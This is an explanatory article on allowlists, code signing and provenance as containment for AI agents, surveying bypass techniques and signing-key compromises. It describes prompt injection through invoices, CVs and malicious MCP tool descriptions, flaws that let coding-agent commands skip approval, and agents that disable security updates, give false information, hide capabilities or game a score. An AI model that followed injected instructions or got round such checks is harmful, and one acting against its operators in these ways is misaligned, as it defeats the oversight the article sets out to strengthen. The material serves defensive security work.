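# Execution Allowlists and Signed Provenance as Containment for AI Agents

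## Signatures, allowlists and AI agents: the background

An execution allowlist is a set of rules that lets a computer run only the software on a list. Signed provenance is a digitally signed record of where a piece of software came from and how it was built. Both come from ordinary computer security, where they guard against malware and tampered updates. In 2025 and 2026, security agencies and software companies began to propose similar controls for AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling software tools, often without a person approving each step. The full proposal would allow an agent to run only approved, signed software, and the systems around it to carry out only requests with a valid signature from an authorised key.

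Parts of this approach are already official advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which tells organisations to restrict agents to an approved list of tools and tool versions, give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and refuse any agent or key missing from a central registry. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) set out a plan for Windows 11 to list only tool servers whose developers have signed the code. Neither publication presents signing as sufficient, and how much it contributes depends on what a signature proves.

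### From a hash to a chain of certificates

Signing a file usually starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called the message digest. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires that it be computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs that produce the same digest. Anyone who has the correct digest of a file can therefore detect a change by computing the digest again. But the correct digest can be hard to obtain, because an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the digest beside it too.

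A digital signature removes that difficulty by tying the digest to a secret. The signer generates a pair of mathematically related keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign, the signer's software hashes the file and combines the digest with the private key. To verify, the recipient's software hashes the file again and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. In RSA, one of the three methods that NIST approves, the public key is a pair of numbers (n, e) and the private key is (n, d), where n is the product of two large secret primes. Leaving aside some padding, the signer turns the digest h into the signature s = hᵈ mod n, and the verifier checks that sᵉ mod n gives back h. The two exponents undo each other, but nobody knows a practical way to work out d from n and e on an ordinary computer when the primes are large enough. (A large quantum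 computer would be another matter, and NIST does not expect these methods to withstand one.)

A valid signature thus shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not who that person is. NIST points out that anyone can generate a consistent key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The signature also does not show whether the owner still has sole control of the key, because a thief's signature has the same form as the owner's.

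A certificate is a small signed file that links a public key to a named party. A certificate authority (CA) checks the party's identity and signs the file with its own key. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) specifies the certificate format used across the internet. In this format, the certificate also includes the issuer's name, a serial number and the dates between which it is valid.

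The same problem now applies to the CA's public key, which the verifier needs and must know is genuine. Another CA may have certified that key, but the chain of certificates has to end at a root, one of a limited number of CA keys that the computer already holds. For a signed program, a root CA might sign an intermediate CA's certificate, and the intermediate CA might sign the developer's. The verifying software checks each signature and validity period in the chain, and should also check that no issuer has revoked a certificate, meaning withdrawn it early.

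The root CA signs its own certificate, which proves nothing about its owner because anyone can make a self-signed certificate. Computers accept the root because the maker of the operating system or an administrator put it there. Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018) write in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* that the trustworthiness of a trust anchor (the stored root) depends on how people install, store and manage it. An administrative decision therefore establishes trust in the root, and cryptographic signatures extend that trust to the developer.

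### Code signing, allowlisting and provenance

Code signing applies this machinery to software. Cooper and colleagues, in the same bulletin, divide the work among a developer, who writes or builds the code, a signer, who guards the private key and decides what to sign, and a verifier, often a component of the operating system, which checks the signature. They say the signature identifies whoever controlled the code when it was signed and shows that nobody has modified it since. The signer need not have written the code, and may have been wrong to accept it.

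Their list of threats consists of stolen signing keys, certificates issued without authority, misplaced trust in keys or certificates, signatures on unauthorised or malicious code, and insecure cryptography. All but the last can occur when the cryptography is sound and the signature verifies.

An allowlist controls which programs a machine may run. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) contrasts this with antivirus software, which blocks known bad programs and lets the rest run. Because an allowlist blocks everything except known good programs, it can stop malware that nobody has seen before. An entry can identify a program by its location on disk, its name, its publisher's signature or its hash. A publisher entry admits everything the publisher signs, including future versions, while a hash entry admits one exact file and must be replaced after every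 update.

Provenance is the history of a piece of software before the publisher signs the finished file. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where and how the software was built, and from what source code. If an intruder slips code in during the build, the publisher may sign the result in good faith, and the signature will verify. An accurate build record gives an investigator or an automatic check some chance of noticing that the finished file doesn't match its source code. When Microsoft requires code signing "to establish provenance", it appears to use the word more loosely, to mean only that the signature identifies the publisher.

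### An invoice, a supplier and a payment

Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency regards it as the de facto standard, and the agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes how a request travels. The user types a request, and the model determines what the request requires. A client program turns that into a protocol message, an MCP server (a program that offers tools) matches the message to a tool, and the tool does the work and returns a result. This round trip is called a tool call.

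Suppose a company gives its accounts agent tools to read incoming invoices, search the supplier database and send payments, and asks it to pay this morning's invoice.

The client and any MCP servers on the company's own machines are ordinary programs, so the operating system can verify their signatures and look them up on an allowlist when they start, before the first call. It can't do this for a remote server that another company runs. The client can verify the remote machine's certificate, which shows whose server it is but not what code it is running.

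The servers then send the agent a plain-language description of each tool. At this point the client can apply an allowlist of tools and versions, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends. The descriptions need protecting too, because the model uses them to choose tools. Microsoft's plan therefore bars servers from changing their tool definitions while running.

When the agent calls the invoice reader, the text of the invoice is added to the model's input. If suppliers signed their invoices, the company could check who sent them, but not whether the goods had arrived. The agent then passes the supplier's name to the database tool and gets back an account number. The NSA notes that MCP does not itself check the integrity of messages. The agency recommends adding signatures to sensitive messages, with an expiry time and protection against replay, so that nobody along the way can alter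 the account number or resend an old reply.

The last step is the payment call, which includes a payee, an account and an amount. If the agent has its own key, its software can sign the request, and a gateway in front of the payment system can reject any request without a valid signature from a registered agent. The gateway can also check the payee against a list of approved suppliers.

### The hijacked agent, the misbehaving agent and the malicious tool

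The invoice may contain text that the model takes for an instruction, for example to pay a different account. The agent is then a hijacked agent, meaning that an outsider is steering it, in this case through prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how language models work. Developers can properly defend against SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes an outsider's data as a command, because a database can keep commands apart from data. A language model has no such division, since it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. One of the article's examples is a CV with hidden text telling a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. This is an indirect injection because the candidate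 does it without access to the recruiter's system.

David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts "confused deputy", an older term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges.

An agent can also act against its operator's wishes without an attacker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. The Centre adds that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities. An accounts agent scored on the number of invoices it clears might pay one that the company is disputing. The gateway cannot distinguish this agent from a hijacked one, because both send payment requests with the right key and a valid signature.

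A malicious tool is one whose own code works against the user, whoever is steering the agent. The payment program might pay the right bill but also send the company's account details to a stranger. In practice this case overlaps with hijacking, because the model reads the text that tools return. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that also used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool descriptions steered the agent into exposing the user's messages. The malicious server had presented a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it later, so the instruction the user approved was no longer the one in use.

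An allowlist can keep out a malicious tool if someone recognises it as malicious before approving it. It is less effective against a hijacked or misbehaving agent, which may do harm using only software that is already approved.

### Four questions about one payment

It is easy to run together four questions that one could ask about the payment tool:

- Who made this software?
- Has it changed?
- May it run here?
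- Is this use of it right?

Checking a tool's signature identifies who signed it, though not necessarily who made it, and detects only changes made after signing. It doesn't show whether the company wants the tool. A respectable publisher may sign a remote-control program that doesn't belong on an accounts server, and the allowlist is meant to keep such a program out.

Adding a program to an allowlist approves it in advance for every use. The same payment tool, with the same hash, can pay the electricity bill or empty the account. Inspecting the file cannot distinguish the right payment from the wrong one, because they differ only in how the tool is used.

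The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a scenario in which a company lets an agent install security patches and gives it broad write access. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both. It would still delete the logs even if every program involved had a valid signature and was on the allowlist.

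Making the agent sign its requests as well would not close the gap. Like a signature on software, a signature on a request shows only which key signed it and that nobody altered it on the way. A hijacked agent signs the fraudulent payment with its own valid key, and the signature may even help hide the fraud. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool, inherits the excessive privileges of a procurement agent and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions took place under a trusted agent's identity.

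A rule about the content of the request, such as a maximum amount or a fixed list of payees, can help. Signatures can protect the rule from tampering, but someone still has to write it, and it will catch only the wrong uses its author described beforehand.

### What containment would mean

Containment means a stated limit on the harm possible even when the agent or a tool is working against its operator. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and Microsoft both speak of limiting the "blast radius". Making an attack less likely is a separate goal. A filter that catches 99 out of 100 injected instructions is useful, but it does not limit the harm the remaining one can do.

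The accounts agent might be limited to paying out £5,000 a day, and only to suppliers that a person has approved, whatever the model outputs. This limit holds only if a component called an enforcement point checks the rule and can refuse payments, and if the agent cannot change the rule or go around it. If the agent can add suppliers to the approved list, the restriction on payees is ineffective. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges, and the same reasoning applies to any list that a limit relies on.

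Allowing an agent to run only signed software narrows the set of programs, but it is not yet a limit in this sense, because its effect depends on the worst those programs can do. For prompt injection, David C suggests estimating the worst case by assuming that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. The same assumption works for a misbehaving agent, since the company's loss is the same whether the attacker or the agent initiates the action. It is too narrow for a malicious tool, whose code runs with whatever access its process has to files, networks and keys on the machine. That access may be far wider than the functions the tool advertises to the agent. Limiting the harm from a malicious tool therefore requires isolating the tool itself, as the NSA recommends for tools that agents call through MCP.

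## Allowlists that decide what may run

An execution allowlist takes effect when a program starts. Suppose the accounts agent needs to read an invoice, and its software asks the operating system to start a PDF reader. Before any of the reader's code runs, the enforcement point examines the file. It can compute the file's hash, verify its signature, and note its folder and version number. It compares what it finds with the rules and either allows the launch or returns an error.

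App Control for Business, which older documents call Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC), is the stronger of two allowlisting systems in Windows. Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules* sets out the order of precedence for its rules. App Control looks first for a rule that denies the file, then for one that allows it. If it finds neither, it can check whether an approved installation program put the file there, and then whether Microsoft's reputation service rates the file as good. An administrator has to switch on these last two checks. If no rule or check allows the file, it does not run.

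This default refusal is not always switched on. Sedgewick and colleagues describe an audit mode, which logs unlisted programs but lets them run, and enforcement modes that ask the user about an unlisted program or block only programs on a denylist. App Control policies start in audit mode, and unless an administrator sets another option, they restrict only code in the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. A company could therefore truthfully report that its agent machines have an App Control policy even though the agent can start any program.

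An allowlist also controls only whether a program may start. Microsoft's *Security considerations for AppLocker* warns that AppLocker, the older of the two Windows systems, does not control what an application does once it is running. Sedgewick and colleagues write that most allowlisting products check files in storage and do not detect changes to a program in memory.

The list also needs protection from the agent. AppLocker merges rules set on the individual machine with those the organisation distributes, so someone with administrator rights on the machine can add permissions. App Control offers a better defence because an organisation can sign its policy, and the machine then accepts only updates signed with certificates that the policy names. Policies are unsigned by default.

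### Rules by path, hash and publisher

A path rule allows any program in a given folder to run. It needs almost no maintenance, since an updated program normally stays in the same folder. But Sedgewick and colleagues call the path a very weak attribute when used alone, because any malicious file that reaches the folder will run. The rule's security therefore depends on who can write to the folder. When a program launches, App Control checks that only administrators can do so, although an organisation can turn this check off. Microsoft still rates path rules below signature rules because folder permissions can change. An agent needs at least one folder where it can save its work, and a path rule that covered this folder would let the agent run any program it saved there.

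A hash rule allows one exact file, regardless of its name or location. App Control leaves the signature out of the hash, so a publisher can re-sign an unchanged program without breaking the rule. After each update, the administrator should use the signature to confirm that the new file is genuine, then add its hash and remove the old one. The program stops working if they forget to add the new hash, and a version with known flaws remains approved if they forget to remove the old one.

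A publisher rule in App Control combines a certificate authority's certificate with the company name on the publisher's own certificate. Microsoft's *Understanding the publisher rule condition in AppLocker* ranks such rules as easier to maintain than hashes and more secure than paths. They need changing only when the organisation takes on a new supplier or a supplier changes its signing key. But they also allow old versions with known vulnerabilities, other signed products from the supplier that the organisation may not need, and anything a thief signs with the supplier's stolen key.

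App Control has several levels in between. One adds a minimum version number to the publisher. Another combines the publisher, the file's original name and a minimum version, so it admits one product from that version onwards. A level broader than the publisher rule names only the CA's certificate and admits software from every company with a signing certificate issued under it.

Organisations can mix these levels. Microsoft gives the example of a department whose servers run signed software from a few suppliers and one unsigned program that the department wrote itself and rarely updates. The administrator installs everything on a reference server, generates publisher rules for the signed software and a hash rule for the internal program, and runs the policy in audit mode to see what it would block before enforcing it. After that, the administrator needs a new rule when the internal program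 is updated, but not when the same suppliers update their software.

### Forty programs on one agent machine

Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent machine has 40 programs, each a single file that is updated monthly. With hash rules, the administrator must replace 40 × 12 = 480 hashes a year. At ten minutes per update, this takes 80 hours. Software can compute the hashes, so most of that time would go to checking that each update is genuine and that the program still works.

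Suppose the 40 programs come from six publishers. Six publisher rules cover all of them, and the rules might need no changes in an ordinary year. But if each publisher has signed 200 products, the machine will accept 1,200 products, most of them in every version ever signed, when it needs only 40. An agent that can download files could fetch and start any of the other 1,160, which may well include remote-control programs and debuggers.

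The combined rule is a reasonable compromise. The machine needs 40 such rules, one for each program. If one update in ten fixes a serious flaw, and the administrator raises the minimum version only for those updates, the rules need 48 changes a year. The machine then blocks the publishers' other products and the versions known to be dangerous, but it still allows whatever the publisher signs next under the same file name.

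| Type of rule | Number of rules | Changes a year | What the machine accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 40 | 480 | 40 exact files |
| Publisher, file name and minimum version | 40 | 48 | The 40 programs, from the minimum version onwards |
| Publisher | 6 | Near zero | About 1,200 products, old and new versions |
| Path | 1 | Near zero | Anything that someone can write to the folder |

The numbers of publishers, products and serious flaws are invented, but the trade-off does not depend on them. Sedgewick and colleagues conclude that combining signatures and hashes generally gives the most accurate list, but concede that maintaining it can be a significant burden. If the list is updated late, the machine may block a security patch.

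Many organisations therefore automate updates to the list. They name a trusted updater, often the software that distributes patches, and whatever it installs is added automatically. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Windows Defender application control* describes this as a way to reduce management overhead. On a machine that runs an AI agent, it creates a dependency that is easy to miss, because an agent that can tell the updater to install something can extend its own allowlist, however many hash rules the list contains.

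### Windows, macOS and Linux

AppLocker controls programs, scripts, installers, packaged apps and libraries (shared code that programs load), though Microsoft's *Working with AppLocker rules* notes that the library rules are off by default. It can apply a rule to a single user or group, so an organisation could give an agent's account a much shorter allowlist than it gives the people who use the same machine. According to Microsoft's *AppLocker*, the policy by default covers only code that starts in a user's context, so the administrator has to extend it to cover an agent that runs as a background system service.

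Microsoft describes AppLocker as defence in depth, "not considered a defensible Windows security feature", and does not recommend relying on it against a determined attacker. It directs organisations that want robust protection to App Control, and now updates AppLocker only with security fixes.

App Control arrived with Windows 10 and covers drivers as well as applications. Microsoft designed it as a security feature under its servicing criteria, the rules it uses to decide which weaknesses to fix in security updates. App Control evaluates every process that runs, including Windows' own. Microsoft warns that a policy that doesn't trust the Windows signers can slow the machine or stop it from starting properly, and it advises administrators to build on its templates. In practice, most policies therefore begin by trusting Microsoft, whose operating system includes script engines and administrative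 tools.

On a Mac, the equivalent check is Gatekeeper. Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS* explains that when a user opens software downloaded from outside the App Store, Gatekeeper verifies that it comes from an identified developer, has not been altered and is notarised by Apple. To notarise software, Apple scans it automatically after the developer submits it. According to Apple's *Signing your apps for Gatekeeper*, software that passes gets a ticket, which Gatekeeper recognises. Gatekeeper also asks the user to approve downloaded software the first time it opens. A later edition of Apple's guide, *Review Gatekeeper security technology and runtime protection*, adds that Gatekeeper tracks the provenance of files that downloaded software has written.

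Gatekeeper is closer to a filter against known malware and anonymous developers than to an organisation's allowlist. It allows notarised products from every developer Apple has identified, far more than the 1,200 products in the example. Its last check also relies on the user knowing whether they meant to open a program, and if an agent downloaded it, the user may not know why it is there.

Red Hat Enterprise Linux includes an allowlisting service called fapolicyd, short for File Access Policy Daemon. Red Hat's *Blocking and allowing applications by using fapolicyd* describes it as one of the most efficient ways to stop untrusted applications. Its allowlist consists of the package manager's database of installed software and any files that an administrator adds, and Red Hat says that it blocks applications unknown to these sources. An agent with permission to install packages can therefore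 add to the allowlist. Oracle's *About the File Access Policy Daemon* explains that fapolicyd comes with two sets of rules, that the default set is slightly more permissive, and that an administrator can allow a program for one user and deny it to everyone else.

### The evidence that allowlisting works

Ordinary malware usually has to put a new program on the machine and then start it. An allowlist prevents the program from starting by refusing to run anything not on the list. Sedgewick and colleagues write that a properly configured allowlist can stop most malware and can do significantly better than antivirus software against unknown threats. ASD regularly cites application control as one of the most effective measures against malware that arrives as executable files. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, recommends application control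 against many of those techniques in *Execution Prevention*.

These are expert judgements, not measured infection rates, but governments have acted on them. Australia's Essential Eight, a set of baseline security measures with three maturity levels, includes application control. Microsoft says AppLocker can satisfy the first level, while the second and third call for App Control along with Microsoft's list of programs to block.

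Sedgewick and colleagues recommend that organisations first consider the allowlisting system built into the operating system, test it in audit mode, including how it handles an update, and introduce it in phases. They also say organisations should expect to need dedicated staff. They consider allowlisting most practical on centrally managed machines with a consistent workload, and generally not feasible on home and small-office computers without central management. Their clearest example of success is a kiosk where users can run only a web browser.

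A dedicated server for the accounts agent is quite like that kiosk. It runs the same invoice reader, database client and payment program every day, so the administrator could probably list them all by hash. A machine used by an agent that writes software is almost nothing like the kiosk.

### Getting past the list

Some approved programs can run other code. A debugger, for example, loads and controls another program, and a build tool follows instructions in a project file. If such a tool is on the allowlist, an attacker may be able to use it to run code that the list would have refused. The tool is genuine, so its signature check passes and the enforcement point correctly lets it start.

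Much of the best evidence for this weakness comes from Microsoft, which maintains a public list of such programs. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Microsoft recommended block rules* (2019) alerted administrators to the list that May. BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022), an article on a technology blog, reproduced the version of 13 May 2022, which had 41 files. Microsoft compiled the list with outside security researchers and recommends blocking every file on it that an organisation does not specifically require. In March 2025, paulberg (2025) repeated this advice on Microsoft's own blog in *Application Control for Business, Schema Definition*. Microsoft's *Application Control for Windows*, the index to the product's documentation, links to a page titled "Applications that can bypass App Control and how to block them".

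Many of the listed programs are Microsoft's own, so a rule that trusts Microsoft as a publisher allows them all to run. The block list stops them, but it is a denylist, so it can only include programs that someone has already found to be dangerous. Allowlists were meant to avoid this weakness. The list must also be kept accurate. For example, older versions of BGInfo, a small Microsoft utility on the list, have a flaw that a later release fixed. Their signatures are still valid, so administrators have to block them by version number. In July 2025 the security company Varonis reported in *Copy-Paste Pitfalls* that an incorrect version number in Microsoft's suggested AppLocker block list had left a gap.

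Drivers present a similar problem, but the stakes are higher because they often run in the kernel, where they can interfere with the component that enforces the allowlist. A driver is software that lets the operating system work with a device. Windows has strict signing requirements for drivers, and attackers have responded by bringing a legitimate driver that has a valid signature and a known flaw. The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for three years* names Slingshot, InvisiMole, RobbinHood and Lojax among the cases.

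Microsoft addresses this with a second block list, which has been on by default since the 2022 update to Windows 11. Microsoft does not promise that the list covers every vulnerable driver. New versions typically come with major Windows releases, once or twice a year, and the company often holds back entries because blocking a driver can crash the computer or make a device malfunction. It publishes a fuller list for administrators willing to test it.

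For some years, Microsoft's standard driver block list did not work as the company had described. The security researcher Will Dormann found that Windows was not downloading new versions of the list, and The Stack reported that a fully patched Windows 10 machine still had driver rules from December 2019. Microsoft corrected the updates in October 2022. A narrow allowlist would have been less exposed to this failure because it would have admitted only the drivers that the machine's hardware needed. Microsoft recommends an explicit allowlist over the block list wherever feasible.

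The remaining gap is scripts, which are programs that another program, called the script host, reads and runs. AppLocker can control a script only if the host checks with AppLocker before running it and enforces the result. AppLocker covers PowerShell scripts, batch files and two older Windows script languages, but not, for example, Perl scripts or macros in Office documents.

App Control relies on the same cooperation. According to Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)*, App Control checks whether a script is approved, but the script host determines how to handle the result. The Windows Script Host refuses to run an unapproved script, while PowerShell runs it in a restricted mode. This mode forbids actions such as attaching to another PowerShell session on the machine, according to Microsoft's *How App Control works*. Because unapproved scripts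 can still run in this mode, the log can record a script as "blocked" even though some or all of it ran.

An operating system update can stop a script host from enforcing an allowlist. In 2025 the software company Patch My PC reported that a new release of Windows 11 ran unapproved PowerShell scripts with full capabilities, even under AppLocker rules that should have put them into the restricted mode. The same fault affected Windows Server 2025. The rules had not changed, so an administrator who reviewed only the policy would have seen nothing wrong.

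### Interpreters and agents that write code

Python and many other languages run through an interpreter, a program that reads source code and carries it out. The operating system treats the interpreter as the program being started and the script as a file the interpreter opens. Many Python and Java engines do not check with App Control, so according to Microsoft, a policy that allows such an engine implicitly allows every script it runs.

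This gap is tolerable in an office, because most employees never need Python and the administrator can leave it off the list. But a coding agent needs Python constantly. It writes new programs, runs them, reads the errors and tries again. These programs have no publisher, and nobody could have listed them beforehand.

A coding agent that writes and runs 50 scripts a day would create 12,500 new files over 250 working days, compared with 480 hash changes on the machine with 40 programs. A person who spent two minutes reviewing each script before approving it would need more than 400 hours a year, and two minutes is not long enough to find a carefully hidden fault. An organisation could instead sign each script automatically, but a hijacked agent's scripts would get the same signature.

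Compiled languages present the same difficulty. The compiler produces a new program file, which a strict allowlist would block because it is unsigned and unlisted. To run the program, the developer has to exempt the compiler's output folder. The agent can write to that folder, so the exemption is the weakest kind of path rule.

A footnote in an old version of Microsoft's block list, which the Geeks.fyi forum reposted as *Microsoft recommended block rules*, recommends blocking Microsoft's build tool, MSBuild, on ordinary users' machines but allowing it on development machines. *Disable or Restrict Microsoft Build Engine (MSBuild.exe) (CM0130)*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), likewise advises organisations to disable or restrict the tool. This is sensible advice for people, but a coding agent's machine is by definition a development machine, so the exemption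 applies to the agent.

The accounts agent does not write programs, but it may still need an interpreter, because many MCP servers are Python or JavaScript programs. The administrator approves the interpreter to run the invoice reader. If the agent can also save a file and run the interpreter on it, it can run any script. Approving the interpreter also allows a malicious tool written in the same language to run, because the operating system checks only the interpreter.

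The allowlist still applies when a script tries to start a separate program, because the enforcement point checks that launch like any other. Microsoft makes this point about batch files, which App Control does not directly control either. A hijacked coding agent therefore could not simply download an unlisted program file and start it. But a Python script rarely needs another program to do damage. It can use the interpreter's own functions to read files, delete them and send them over the network, within its account's permissions.

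The allowlist therefore barely changes the worst case for an agent with a general-purpose interpreter, because the agent can still do anything its account can do. One remedy is to remove the interpreter, which is practical for the accounts agent if its tools come as compiled, signed programs. The other is to restrict what the interpreter can reach while it runs, either with a limited mode like PowerShell's or by isolating the whole process from the rest of the machine.

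### Command allowlists inside coding agents

Coding agents usually have their own allowlist, separate from the operating system's. The agent works largely by writing commands for a shell, the program that runs typed commands. By default, the agent's software asks the user before running each one. A long task can involve hundreds of commands, so the user can list some that need no approval, such as the one that runs the project's tests.

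This kind of allowlist can distinguish between uses of the same program, which the operating system's allowlist cannot do. For example, a version-control program can display a project's history or delete it. The agent's software checks the whole command, so it can allow the first use but require approval for the second.

The weakness is that the agent's software checks the text of a command before the shell has interpreted it. Shell grammar is complicated, and the shell substitutes values, joins commands together and expands abbreviations before it starts anything. The checker has to predict exactly how the shell will interpret the command, and any mistake could let it bypass the list. The operating system does not have to make this prediction, because it acts when a program file is about to start.

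Such disagreements have occurred in several leading products. Their makers and outside researchers have published the flaws, some of them in the CVE catalogue, the standard public register of software vulnerabilities:

- In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, CVE-2025-54131 let commands outside the user's allowlist run without approval until version 1.3, and CVE-2026-22708 opened a similar gap that version 2.3 closed.
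- In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, CVE-2025-54795 was an error in interpreting commands that let an untrusted command run without the usual confirmation, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.20.
- In Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the command line, the security company Tracebit found in 2025 that the check could accept a command that did more than the user had approved, and Google fixed the fault in version 0.1.14.

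All of these flaws were most dangerous when an attacker hijacked the agent. The attacker first had to get text in front of the model, for instance in a file in a project the user had downloaded. The faulty check then let the agent's command run without giving the user a chance to refuse it. Each repair fixed one case where the checker and the shell interpreted a command differently, but could not show that no other cases remained.

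Even a perfect checker would not solve the interpreter problem. If the user has approved the command that runs the project's tests, and the agent can edit those tests, the agent can put any code in them. The checker would still correctly recognise the command as approved, because only the tests have changed.

The vendors have since moved part of the job to the operating system. In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, however the command is worded and whatever programs it starts. Google offered an optional sandbox for Gemini CLI. Also in October 2025, Cursor made a sandbox the default for its agent's commands on macOS, with access to the project folder but not the internet. This sandbox applied only to commands that were not on the user's allowlist, so adding a command to the list,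 which had previously let it run without asking the user, now also let it run outside the sandbox.

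## How signing keys are stolen and certificates wrongly issued

A publisher rule admits whatever a named supplier signs. It therefore relies on two organisations outside the machine: the supplier, which must stop anyone else from signing with its key, and the CA, which must not give anyone else a certificate in the supplier's name. Both have failed many times, in five ways:

- An intruder copies a publisher's private key.
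- An intruder uses a publisher's signing system without taking the key.
- An impostor deceives a CA about who they are.
- An intruder breaks into the CA itself.
- Weak cryptography lets an outsider forge a certificate or work out a private key.

In each case the attacker can end up with malware whose signature verifies. Investigators can show this abuse when they find malware that carries the signature. Sometimes they can show only exposure, meaning that an outsider had the opportunity to take or use a key.

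### Stolen keys

The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. It included device drivers with valid signatures. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) attributes these signatures to keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies located close to each other. Windows accepted the drivers as the work of those companies.

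A 2026 case shows how hard it can be to tell whether anyone has stolen a key. An attacker compromised Axios, a library that many developers build into their software, and on 31 March an automated job at OpenAI downloaded and ran the malicious version. The job was part of the process that signs OpenAI's Mac applications. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), it had access to the certificate and notarisation material for ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and both versions of Codex, the company's coding agent. Anyone who copied this material could have made their own software look like OpenAI's.

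The certificate was exposed to the malicious code, but OpenAI concluded that the code had probably not taken it, partly because of when the code ran and when the job loaded the certificate. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway. With help from an outside forensics firm, it also reviewed every notarisation that used the old certificate and checked its published software for unauthorised changes. It found no unexpected notarisations and no malware signed in its name.

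Once OpenAI had stopped new notarisations under the old certificate, macOS would block any fake application signed with it unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI could therefore give its users until 8 May to update before it fully revoked the certificate, which would also stop new downloads and first launches of its own older applications. An allowlist that checked only for OpenAI's signature, such as one set up so that a company's developers could use Codex, would have accepted the fake applications.

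OpenAI traced the incident to a configuration mistake. The job identified a third-party component by a label that can point to different versions over time, instead of naming one exact version. It also had no minimum waiting period before using newly released packages.

### Signing systems used without taking the key

An intruder who can send files to a publisher's signing system can sign malware without copying the key. This happened to Bit9, an American company that sold allowlisting software. In February 2013 it announced that intruders had gained temporary access to one of its code-signing certificates and had signed malware with it. Bit9 had failed to install its own product on a handful of its computers. The malware reached three customers, whose allowlists trusted software signed by Bit9.

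The incident matters for AI agents because the maker of an allowlisting product is usually a trusted signer on every machine the product protects. An organisation may carefully choose which publishers to trust for its agent and forget that it also trusts this company.

A publisher may also sign malware unknowingly, without anyone stealing a key, if malicious code enters the software while it is being built. Kim and colleagues describe Induc, malware first found in 2009 that infected the tools of developers who used the Delphi programming language. These developers compiled the malicious code into their own programs, and some signed and distributed the result. The researchers estimated that variants of Induc could spread from 180 developers' machines to 93,016 others, or about 517 for each developer's machine.

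In November 2026 the security company Kaspersky published its investigation of an attack on a Russian software developer that had asked for help in June 2025. The Hacker News' *BO Team Exploits Log4Shell in VMware vCenter, Compromises Russian Firm's Code-Signing Server* (2026) reports that the intruders spent several months in the developer's network and compromised both the systems that built its software and the server that signed it. Kaspersky thought the intrusion was likely to lead to an attack on the developer's customers, but investigators have not confirmed any malicious release. Everything the developer signed in those months has a valid signature, so customers can't use the signature to decide which files to trust.

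### Certificates issued to impostors

In January 2001 the certificate authority VeriSign issued two code-signing certificates in the name of "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who falsely claimed to work there. Kim and colleagues attribute this to human error during the identity check. They add that companies outside the software industry may be easier targets for impostors, because they don't need signing certificates and so don't expect anyone to obtain one in their name.

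A trade in such certificates grew over the following years. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Gates and colleagues, 2018) examined four leading vendors of certificates for signing Windows programs. Buyers still had to sign the malware themselves. By 2025, a group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest was selling signing as a service, in which customers uploaded a malicious file and got it back signed.

Fox Tempest obtained its certificates from Artifact Signing (formerly Azure Trusted Signing), a Microsoft service that issues certificates valid for only 72 hours to developers who pass an identity check. Microsoft says the group created over a thousand certificates and set up hundreds of accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to do so. Because the identity check is detailed, Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen identities of people or organisations in the United States and Canada.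 *Disrupting Fox Tempest*, Microsoft's account of its lawsuit against the group, adds that the operators fabricated identities and impersonated legitimate organisations.

The explanation of how the operators passed the identity check is partly inference, but the abuse is well documented. Customers paid thousands of dollars, with faster service for those who paid more, and Microsoft puts the proceeds in the millions. One customer, the ransomware group Vanilla Tempest, began using the service to sign fake Microsoft Teams installers in about June 2025 and advertised them to people searching for the real program. The installers opened a back door into the victim's computer, which in some cases led to ransomware. Microsoft says criminals using the service infected thousands of machines, and links the service to several ransomware families, including Rhysida, Qilin and Akira.

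The service had been running since at least May 2025, and Microsoft began tracking the group that September. As Microsoft disabled accounts and revoked certificates, the operators adapted, moving their customers to rented virtual machines in February 2026. In May 2026 Microsoft seized the group's website, took hundreds of those machines offline and announced that it had revoked over a thousand certificates. It also tightened its identity checks. The operators then tried to move their business to another company's signing service.

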